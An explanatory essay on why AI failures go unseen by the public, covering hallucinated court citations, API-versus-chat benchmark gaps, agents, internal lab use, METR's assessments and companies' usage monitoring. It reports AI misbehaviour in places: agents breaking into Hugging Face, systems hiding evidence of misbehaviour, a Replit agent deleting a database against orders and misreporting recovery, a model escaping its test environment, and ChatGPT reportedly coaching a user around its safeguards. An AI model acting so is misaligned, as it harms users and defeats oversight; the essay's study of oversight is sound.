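Lawyers and people who represent themselves have often submitted court filings that cite cases a chatbot made up. An invented citation looks as convincing to the person who files it as any other fluent error does. But the opponent reads the filing to find fault with it, and looking up a case takes a minute. The judge can demand an explanation, and courts publish many of their decisions.

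The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material hallucinated by AI. It held 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the company Vaquill. The database grew by about five decisions a day between those dates.

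Among the 50 newest decisions in a copy of the database from May 2026, 42 involved something fabricated, usually a case that did not exist. Only one was solely about a filing's misrepresentation of a real case. Many misrepresentations probably go unnoticed, because catching one requires reading the case and understanding the argument, though chatbots may also invent cases more often than they misdescribe them.

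Even courts miss some of these errors at first. In May 2026 Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order in a case where, according to the database, both the prosecutor and the judge had used fabricated citations. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which specialist legal research tools still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real documents.

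A tenant who asks a chatbot whether her landlord may evict her has no opponent to check the reply. If it wrongly tells her that she must leave, she may move out without a court ever considering the question. The database shows that people find errors when they have a motive and an easy way to check. It cannot show how common the errors are, because nobody knows how many filings people have written with AI. The increase may also come partly from closer checking.

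### Whether better models make the problem smaller

There is good evidence that chatbots are improving. In the BBC's own results from two rounds of testing about six months apart, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Google cut the model's hallucination rate by 38 percentage points from one version to the next.

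A chatbot may also be more reliable than what people would otherwise use. In August 2026, the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on foreign propaganda (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than the search engines to spread them uncritically.

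But the errors that remain may be harder to notice. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, which could subtly support conspiracy theories. A user who checks each fact in such an answer will not find these failures.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current, and several chatbots gave rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, a chatbot also gave inconsistent answers over time, which someone who asked only once would not see.

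A better model can do much less harm and still leave the public knowing less about the harm that remains. Suppose a chatbot gives 200 wrong answers in 1,000, and users recognise 60 of them, leaving 140 unnoticed. A better model gives only 20 wrong answers, but they are subtler and people have come to trust it, so users recognise just one. Unnoticed errors have fallen from 140 to 19, but the errors that anyone could report have also fallen, from 60 to one.

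People may also ask a better model more questions, or more important ones. The share of people who use chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026, according to Reuters Institute surveys cited by EBU and BBC and by Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). If people asked the better chatbot in the example ten times as many questions, they would receive 190 unnoticed errors, more than before.

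### When the checker is wrong

As models become more accurate, a larger share of the complaints about them will be mistaken. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. Specialists supplied the problems and answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them with web access.

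At first the researchers had marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and once those were corrected, Astra's answers proved right in every case. If someone had posted the first results, most readers would reasonably have believed the physicists.

Some of the weaker models made mistakes that an expert would have spotted easily, such as using formulas for five dimensions in a problem with four. Claude Opus 5.5 made subtler mistakes, and in one answer it was wrong about how fast an infinite series converges. It took more work to decide whether the model or the expert was wrong when the model was better.

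Ordinary users can also object to more correct answers than wrong ones. Suppose 10 answers in 1,000 are wrong, and users object to half of those and to 1% of the 990 correct answers. They would make five justified complaints and about ten mistaken ones. A developer who changed the model in response to all of them could make it worse.

### What checking a random sample would settle

Full Fact and the broadcasters chose their own questions, so their results cannot show how often people get wrong answers to the questions they really ask. Independent checkers would need a random sample of real conversations to estimate that rate. If about 5% of answers were wrong, a sample of 1,800 would be enough to estimate it to within one percentage point.

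Researchers could use the same sample to measure r by asking each user, before anyone checked the answer, whether they thought it was correct. A sample of 1,800 with a 5% error rate would contain about 90 wrong answers. If users had doubted nine of those, r would be about 10%, with a plausible range of 5% to 18%. Users' ratings could not replace the experts' checks, because people sometimes approve of conversations that harm them.

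The experience of Chandra and colleagues suggests that two specialists should judge each answer separately, without knowing which model wrote it or what the user thought, and that a third should examine every answer that either of them marks wrong. Rechecking only those answers would correct false alarms but not the errors that both specialists missed, so specialists should also re-examine some of the answers that passed. Sorting the results by subject would show whether r is lower for medicine and law than for cooking or football.

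This would give a reasonable estimate for errors that a user or an expert can catch at the time. For advice that only a later outcome can prove wrong, researchers would have to contact the users again after some months. If one in 50 people who received a certain piece of bad advice came to harm, researchers would need to follow about 150 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A random sample of 1,800 conversations would be unlikely to include that many people who asked the same question.

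## What public chatbots do not show about agents, business use and use inside AI companies

Even a perfect sample of ChatGPT conversations would show only how the model behaves in ChatGPT. A bank may use the same model to answer its customers, a programmer may let it change files on a company's servers, and OpenAI's own staff may use a stronger model that nobody outside the company can try. In each of these settings the model has different instructions, tools and permissions, so it can fail in ways that ChatGPT's users never see.

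### Whether results carry over from one product to another

Businesses usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. Researchers often test models this way too, because it is quicker than typing into a chat window. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) checked whether the API and the chat product give the same results.

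From March to May 2026, the researchers sent identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, both in the chat product and through the closest matching API. The questions came from nine benchmarks on general knowledge, reasoning, social bias, flattery and factual reliability. They asked each question five times, each time in a new browser with no chat history. They sent it to the chat product and the API within seconds of each other to reduce the chance that a company would update its model in between.

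All seven systems were more accurate through the API than in the chat product, by 1.9 to 4.6 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. They were also a little more consistent through the API, where two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% in the chat product.

Some individual differences were much larger. One test of flattery describes a personal dispute twice, with right and wrong reversed the second time, and counts how often the model sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better on this test through the API than through chat. The ranking of the seven systems also changed. The correlation between the API and chat rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. It was 0.96 on a factual test with widely spread scores, but 0.11 on a general knowledge test where all the systems scored about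 92% to 96%.

Wang and colleagues worried about people who use API scores to predict how a chatbot will behave, but the gap between the two is just as much of a problem for anyone who uses the chatbot to judge a business system built on the same model. People who complain that Haiku flatters them in the Claude app may be describing a fault that is much weaker in software that uses the API. The chat product can also look better than the API. GPT-5.3 Instant got 6.1% of the questions on a bias benchmark wrong in ChatGPT and 8.5% wrong through the API. With 200 questions, that is a difference of only about five per attempt, so it may not mean much, but testing only ChatGPT would not have revealed it.

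The researchers could not explain the gap. When they added publicly circulated copies of the chat products' hidden instructions to their API requests, the answers became about as inconsistent as those in the chat products. But the average gap in accuracy, counting differences in either direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the settings that control randomness made no significant difference. Companies generally do not reveal exactly which version of a model their chat products use, so part of the gap may come from slightly different models. The researchers also turned off memory and, where they could, web search and other tools. A business that connects a model to its own tools and documents may therefore see a bigger difference than the researchers did.

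### Agents

When a chatbot fails, the person who asked sees the bad answer. An agent, which works through a task in many steps, can fail by sending an email, changing a record or deleting a file. The person who gave it the task may read only the summary at the end.

Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. Suppose it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, and a task takes 500 steps. About 4.9% of tasks will then include a harmful action (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰), compared with about 0.1% of ten-message chats at the same rate. Few people who hand over a task want to read hundreds of steps, and if only one step is harmful, a user who checks 20 of the 500 at random has a 96% chance of missing it. Real steps are not independent, because an agent that misunderstands its task may repeat the mistake, which would make it easier to spot.

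Agents sometimes harm people who never used them. Over several days in 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for another research group investigated the incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). A company in Hugging Face's position can detect a break-in, but it needs the agent developer's records to find out what the agents were trying to do.

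Those records may be incomplete. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and recommended that companies protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most important security systems. A user who relies on an agent's own account of its work has even less reliable evidence.

Customers have nevertheless made some agent failures public. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with an agent from Replit and posting about his progress on X. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised in public, and the company began separating customers' test databases from their live ones.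 That same month another user publicly reported that Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, had lost his files while trying to move them to a new folder.

These failures were easy to notice because something the user needed had disappeared. If an agent had instead copied Lemkin's database to the wrong place, nothing would have been missing and he might never have known. Both users had lost their own work, so they did not need anyone's permission to talk about it, and Lemkin already had an audience. An employee whose agent deletes the employer's database would probably have to ask before posting about it.

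### Business use

A company that discovers a fault in a model it uses has good reasons to report it only to the provider. The provider can fix the fault, but publicity may bring lawsuits, customer complaints and questions from regulators. The company may also be unsure whether to blame the model or the instructions its staff wrote. Commercial contracts often include confidentiality clauses. Even when the contract allows disclosure, the conversations may contain confidential information about patients or clients.

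Some providers agree not to store a business customer's prompts and replies once the model has answered. This protects a hospital's patients or a law firm's clients if someone breaks into the provider's systems, but it can also remove the evidence of what the model said. If a client complains six months later about advice that came from the model, no record of the conversation will exist unless the business kept its own copy.

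The people a business system affects often can't test it, and some don't know that it exists. A job applicant rejected by a model sees a polite email, but not the model's instructions, her score or the other applications. To test the system as Twitter users tested the photo cropping, she would have to deceive the employer by resubmitting her application under another name.

The employer may not see a pattern either. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model to sort applications, and each has 40 qualified applicants a year who have taken a career break. Without the model, each company would reject 8 of them, but the model's bias raises this to 12. A single company could easily attribute four extra rejections to chance. Across the 1,000 companies there would be 4,000 extra rejections, and the bias would be obvious to anyone who could combine their records.

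The public does find faults in business systems that talk to customers. In April 2025 users of Cursor, a programming tool, asked its support service why they kept being logged out. An AI agent replied that a new policy limited each subscription to one device, but no such policy existed. Users compared notes on Reddit, some cancelled their subscriptions, and the company apologised. This was much like public probing of a chatbot, since many people could see the answer and Cursor could confirm that it was false. Neither is usually true when a model summarises insurance claims for a company's own staff.

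### Models that only the developer uses

Developers commonly use a model inside their own company before they release it, and they never release some models. Unless a law requires a developer to report on this internal use, the developer decides what outsiders learn about it.

Use inside AI companies is a concern partly because the companies use their models to develop the next ones. If a model with aims its developers did not intend writes much of its successor's code and runs many of the experiments that test the successor's safety, it could weaken those tests or pass on its own faults. If this happened with each generation, the problem could become serious before the public had used any of the models involved. The few people who control a very capable model could also gain a great deal of power without anyone outside the company noticing.

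In January 2025 METR argued that testing models before release does not adequately manage such risks. These tests come too late to prevent harm that a model does during training or internal use. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens have to take strict precautions during the research, whether or not it leads to a product.

On the other hand, the developer's staff are experts who use the model all day and have access to its records. They may notice faults that the public would miss, as OpenAI's staff did with their long-running model. Internal use can therefore be a cautious way to test a model, provided the staff recognise the problem and the company is willing to stop. Outsiders cannot know how often the company stops.

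People outside AI companies get some information from system cards, documents in which a developer describes a model's tests and behaviour. Kai Williams's account, reprinted in the newsletter Fred Talks (2026), describes a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at the company, received an email in which an early version of the model told him that it had got out of its restricted test environment. Users could not have discovered this fault because they did not have access to the model.

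Such a disclosure is a good sign, since Anthropic could have kept quiet about a version it wasn't going to release. But a developer chooses which incidents to describe and in how much detail. Outsiders usually can't test the early version, so they can't tell whether later training removed the fault or only made it rarer. If a card mentions no serious incidents, there may have been none, nobody may have noticed them, or the company may have left them out.

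### What METR learned at Anthropic

In 2026 METR, an outside group, saw much more of a developer's internal work than any user could. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used in training, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

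METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, while other analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, but stressed that it was very unsure.

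Faster progress widens the gap between the model the public uses and the one the developer uses. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and progress has doubled in speed, the public is behind by what used to be six months of progress. More development would then take place inside the company before anyone outside could look for faults that appear only in more capable models, and those faults could do damage in the meantime.

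METR could also compare Anthropic's public and internal statements. In an August 2026 public report on the risks of its models, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it said the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

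The numbers differ only slightly, but a reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic more confident than it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Users could not have learned any of this even by trying every released version of Claude.

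Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

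Anthropic's reason for secrecy is serious, because publishing faster ways to build AI could increase the risks that METR was there to assess. Publishing them would also help Anthropic's competitors, so the company has a commercial reason for secrecy too, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

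There is some reason to trust METR's honesty. In May 2026 it published a review finding that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had relied on a small survey of its staff. The review shows that METR is willing to criticise a company it depends on for access, but it is not evidence that METR interpreted the redacted material correctly. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation, writes in a personal capacity that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She therefore argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that evaluators' private judgement is not enough, because a field can't develop safety standards from evidence that only a few people have seen.

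### What regular outside access would have to include

Outsiders have so far had very different amounts of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* summarizes an exercise at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which METR tested internal models and could read their written reasoning. Each company decided which of its non-public evidence METR could use.

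Anthropic later went further in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR and said that evaluators need expertise and must not hold shares in the company they evaluate. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

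Regular access would first have to cover the systems that staff use. Evaluators need to test unreleased models with the same tools, instructions and permissions that the company gives those models, because Wang and colleagues found that even switching from an API to a chat window can change the results. Evaluators also need earlier versions, to check whether a fault described in a system card has gone away or become harder to trigger.

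Evaluators would need records of what the models did, kept where the models can't alter them. Visits alone are not enough. If evaluators are present for 11 weeks of the year, a fault that appears on a random day and disappears within hours has only about a one in five chance of occurring while they are there. With complete records, they could investigate the fault months later. Interviews with staff would help them find incidents that the records don't make obvious, but only if staff can talk without risking their jobs.

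The evaluators should choose which records to read. A random sample guards against a company showing them only its best work, but is a poor way to find rare failures. By the rule of three, 3,000 agent sessions without a serious failure suggest a rate below about one in 1,000. At a company that runs 100,000 sessions a day, that could still mean almost 100 serious failures a day. Evaluators would therefore also need to search the rest of the records for warning signs and test whether the company's own monitoring would catch a failure. In 2026 METR reported finding new weaknesses in such monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its staff had spent three weeks testing at each company, joined at OpenAI by a researcher from another group.

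What evaluators may publish is harder to settle. A company can reasonably object to publishing a training method or a way around its security, but it should not be able to veto a conclusion. The evaluators should at least be free to publish how serious they think each risk is, how confident they are, and how much their view depends on evidence that readers can't see. Where that evidence is ambiguous, a second team could examine it before learning what the first had decided. Readers would have more reason to believe a speed-up of about two if both teams arrived at it, while estimates of 1.3 and 3 would show how much the figure depended on judgement.

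Evaluators with access to developers would still miss most business use, because the records belong to the customers. They would need some of those customers to take part and to keep records for an agreed period, with personal details removed. A hospital or bank could let them check a random sample of the model's work and compare it with what happened to the patients or borrowers. Businesses that volunteer are likely to be more careful than others, so the results would probably make the model look safer than it is elsewhere. A provider could reduce this bias by offering a discount to customers who agree, before they start using the model, to be evaluated if picked at random.

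## Whether companies' own usage data can show what the public cannot see

The provider of an ordinary chatbot already holds the records that an outside evaluator would need. Every message to ChatGPT or Claude passes through the company's servers, and the company can analyse these records, called telemetry, across all its users. It doesn't have to wait for someone to notice a failure (r in the formula N × t × r × s) and post it (s). One failure in the earlier example happened 100 times but had only a 1% chance of producing a public report. A program that searched the records and caught half of the cases would find about 50.

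Only the provider can work out how common a failure is, because only the provider has the conversations in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, of 250,000 conversations from a single week, about 0.51% were about elections or voting and about 0.002% included a request that broke the company's election rules. The second figure is rough, because 0.002% of that sample is five conversations, and a count of five is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about two to twelve.

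### How Clio works

Anthropic did this analysis with a tool now called Anthropic Insights, which it introduced in 2024 as Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio* why providers had found it hard to study their own records. People tell chatbots private things, and reading them can distress reviewers. Users also send millions of messages a day, too many for any team to read, and competitors could learn about a company's customers from published results. Clio avoids most of these problems by having language models read the messages.

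One model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the answers whose numbers are closest. Another model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details. Clio then discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes any summary that still reveals private details. Analysts see the titles, the summaries and the size of each group, but not the conversations.

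To check the results, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on subjects they had chosen. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. It costs only about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

Analysts can use Clio without knowing in advance what they are looking for. At Anthropic, they found a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Someone who read only one of those conversations could easily have missed the pattern.

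However, the rule that discards small groups also hides rare failures. If the minimum were 50 conversations, a company would need to sample about five million for a failure that happens once in 100,000 to form its own group. Clio is therefore better at revealing unexpected habits among many users than at finding the rarest failures. To find those, a company needs a detector built for a particular problem.

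### Estimates from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) used such detectors to estimate that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

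*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly audience at over 800 million people. For 800 million users, OpenAI's percentages come to 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million with indicators of suicidal planning and 1.2 million with heightened attachment. These groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added. Before OpenAI released its percentages, the public had known about such users mainly from lawsuits, press interviews and a few doctors.

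These are estimates of how many people were in distress or attached to the chatbot, not of how often ChatGPT answered them badly. OpenAI said that an update to GPT-5 had reduced the rate of answers that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, but it did not give the original rate. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning received one relevant answer a week, 84,000 of those answers would still be bad in the first case and 4,200 in the second. The updated model met OpenAI's standards in 91% of the company's hardest tests on suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI had chosen those tests because models tend to fail them, so the 9% failure rate is a poor guide to ordinary use.

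Sharma and colleagues, two of the four from Anthropic, looked more directly at what the chatbot did. They used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, searching for exchanges that could leave people less able to think or act for themselves. They rated each conversation on three measures:

- whether it could distort the user's beliefs about reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion;
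- whether it could distort the user's value judgements, as when someone relies on Claude to decide who is right and wrong in their life;
- whether it could distort the user's actions, as when someone sends a partner messages that Claude wrote, word for word.

Anthropic reports severe potential to distort users' beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, their value judgements in about 1 in 2,100, and their actions in about 1 in 6,000. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Mild cases were much more common, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

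Sharma and colleagues tracked how the rates changed using over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. The change came soon after Anthropic released new models, but it continued for months, and the researchers could not identify the cause. People may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Better models may also have made fewer ordinary mistakes for users to complain about, so that these conversations made up a larger share of the rated ones.

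Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Approval fell below average when users had apparently acted on Claude's advice or judgements against their own values, often with signs of regret. But people who had adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it still rated the conversation favourably. This is good evidence that some harmed users will never complain, because they think the chatbot helped them. It also shows how a company can misread its own data, as OpenAI did with users' ratings of the flattering GPT-4o.

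### Rare events and false alarms

Even a very accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a certain failure, and a detector flags 99% of the conversations with the failure (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 99% of those without it (its specificity). In a million conversations, it catches 99 of the 100 failures but also flags 1% of the other 999,900 conversations, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are correct.

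A company that counted every alarm as a failure would conclude that the failure was about 100 times as common as it is. It can subtract the expected false alarms, but it has to know their rate precisely. If the company believes the rate is 0.98% when it is really 1%, it will estimate that the failure occurs in about three conversations in 10,000 instead of one. If it believes the rate is 1.02%, its estimate will be below zero.

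Having people check the alarms helps a great deal. Reviewers who read 1,000 randomly chosen alarms would find about ten real failures, enough to show that the raw count is far too high. They would have much more trouble finding failures the detector missed, because in this example there is only one among the 989,902 conversations that raised no alarm.

OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But its announcement gave no error rates for its own detectors. If its system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 (0.05%), false alarms would account for most of the 0.07% of users it flagged for possible signs of psychosis or mania. Missed cases would make the true figure higher, and some people are careful to hide their distress.

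Anthropic's rates have a similar weakness. The sample of 1.5 million conversations contained roughly 1,140 with severe potential to distort beliefs, so chance alone would change the rate by only about 6% in either direction. Errors by Claude Opus 4.5, the model that rated the conversations, could matter far more. Sharma and colleagues compared its ratings with people's on a four-level scale and found that over 95% were within one level, but this measure counts a moderate case rated as severe as agreement. Opus rated about five times as many conversations moderate for belief distortion as severe. If the number of moderate cases it wrongly rated as severe were even a tenth of the number it rated moderate, they would make up about half of the severe total. The researchers say that their results should not be read as precise estimates.

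### What the records leave out

A company decides what its detectors look for. Sharma and colleagues, for example, count the loss of a skill as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. This is reasonable, since few people are worse off because they can't navigate by the stars. But many teachers would call it a harm if a student could no longer plan an essay without Claude, and that student might not appear in the paper's figures.

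Experts also disagree about individual answers. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge its models' replies to people in serious distress, the experts agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were bad, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the experts were only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A company that chose stricter experts could report a considerably higher failure rate from the same conversations.

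The records also rarely show what happened to users after their conversations. When someone stops writing, the company may not be able to tell whether they died or switched to another chatbot. Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had adopted false beliefs because of Claude in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their values because of it in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably minimums, because people can regret something without going back to tell the chatbot. They also examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow someone whose beliefs changed over months. Even if they had, they would have needed a comparison group, as in the controlled trials, to show that the chatbot caused the change.

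Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time, so its researchers had to study the trend with conversations that users had chosen to rate, and those users may not be typical. Tamkin, Sharma and their colleagues also left business customers out of their studies, so their results cannot show the failures in business software that the public has little chance of seeing.

A company decides which findings from its usage data to publish. OpenAI did not have to release its mental health estimates, and they were embarrassing enough that a more cautious company might have kept them private. But outsiders can't tell what other estimates a company has made but not published.

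### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students at the local school. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI staff had flagged the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of conversations about gun violence.

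OpenAI has confirmed the main facts. O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers. The company banned the account for breaking its rules but did not tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan for violence. According to the *Journal*, about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert them. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports management decided against it.

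OpenAI's detector flagged the attacker's conversations, and the people who reviewed them took them seriously, but nobody outside the company learned of them until eight people were dead. The ban may have achieved little, because the attacker had a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but it found that account only after the attacker's name became public.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its rules for contacting the police more flexible "several months ago", and that OpenAI would report the account to them if it discovered the account today. Global News asked exactly when the rules had changed and got no answer. If the new rules were in force before the attack, OpenAI could have used them to recheck old cases and might have reported this one in time. The minister, Evan Solomon, later said the company would recheck previously flagged cases, but BetaKit's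 *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that OpenAI did not specifically confirm this.

The public waited even longer to learn what ChatGPT had said, until the magazine *Mother Jones* described some of the conversations in September 2026. According to the magazine, ChatGPT had advised the attacker on how to get around its own safeguards, as reported in Winnipeg Free Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). The magazine did not describe its sources. When *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) was published, its reporter was still trying to get answers from OpenAI. If the account is accurate, OpenAI's records contained evidence of a serious fault in the model as well as a dangerous user, and the ban dealt only with the user. British Columbia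 had sued the company in California a few days earlier, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI's decision in June 2025 was harder to get right at the time than it seems in hindsight. Many people write about guns and violence for fiction, for games or out of anger, and hardly any of them attack anyone. With 800 million users, a process that wrongly reported one harmless person in 100,000 would give police the names of about 8,000 innocent people. The law also left the choice to the company. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) explains that Canadian and US law allow a company to give officials personal information in an emergency but do not require it.

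OpenAI now reports more people to law enforcement, and made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for that number. Without knowing how many accounts OpenAI's staff reviewed, or how many of the reports police thought justified, nobody outside the company can tell whether it reports too many people or too few.

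### Ways for outsiders to check

OpenAI has promised to publish regular figures. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's first Community Safety Report is due in 2027. Transparency reports are cheap to produce and cover every user, but the company chooses the definitions and does the counting. To be useful, a report should give the detector's error rates and show how many accounts reached each stage, from the automated alarm to human review, a ban and a call to the police. OpenAI has warned that future estimates may not be comparable with past ones because its methods keep changing. It could largely solve this by applying the old and new methods to the same month of conversations each time it makes a change.

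Outside researchers can ask questions that a company would not think of or would prefer to avoid. Anthropic (2026) ran a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data by outsiders. The Stanford team reported that in over half of the conversations it studied, people gave Claude work that affected others or was hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves.

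The researchers were free to publish unflattering results. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse Claude. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), it removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of the groups in each study, mostly to hide how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had made them misleading.

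The three teams could not read the conversations, so they could not check whether Claude had described them correctly. Anthropic warns that the tool tends to exaggerate harm. If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something, however trivial, and may describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". The company therefore advises against using these groups to estimate how common a harm is. The researchers could practise on WildChat, whose conversations they could read, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading results with Claude's users. The pilot was independent research, but it did not verify Anthropic's own figures.

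An outside group could test a detector without reading anyone's messages. It could write 500 realistic conversations that contain a particular failure, mix them with harmless ones and run them all through a separate copy of the company's system. If the detector caught 400 of the 500, its sensitivity would be about 80%. To be confident that the false alarm rate was below one in 10,000, the group would need about 30,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms, by the rule of three. Invented conversations may be easier to classify than real ones, so the results would probably overstate the detector's accuracy a little, but they would be much better than having no error rates.

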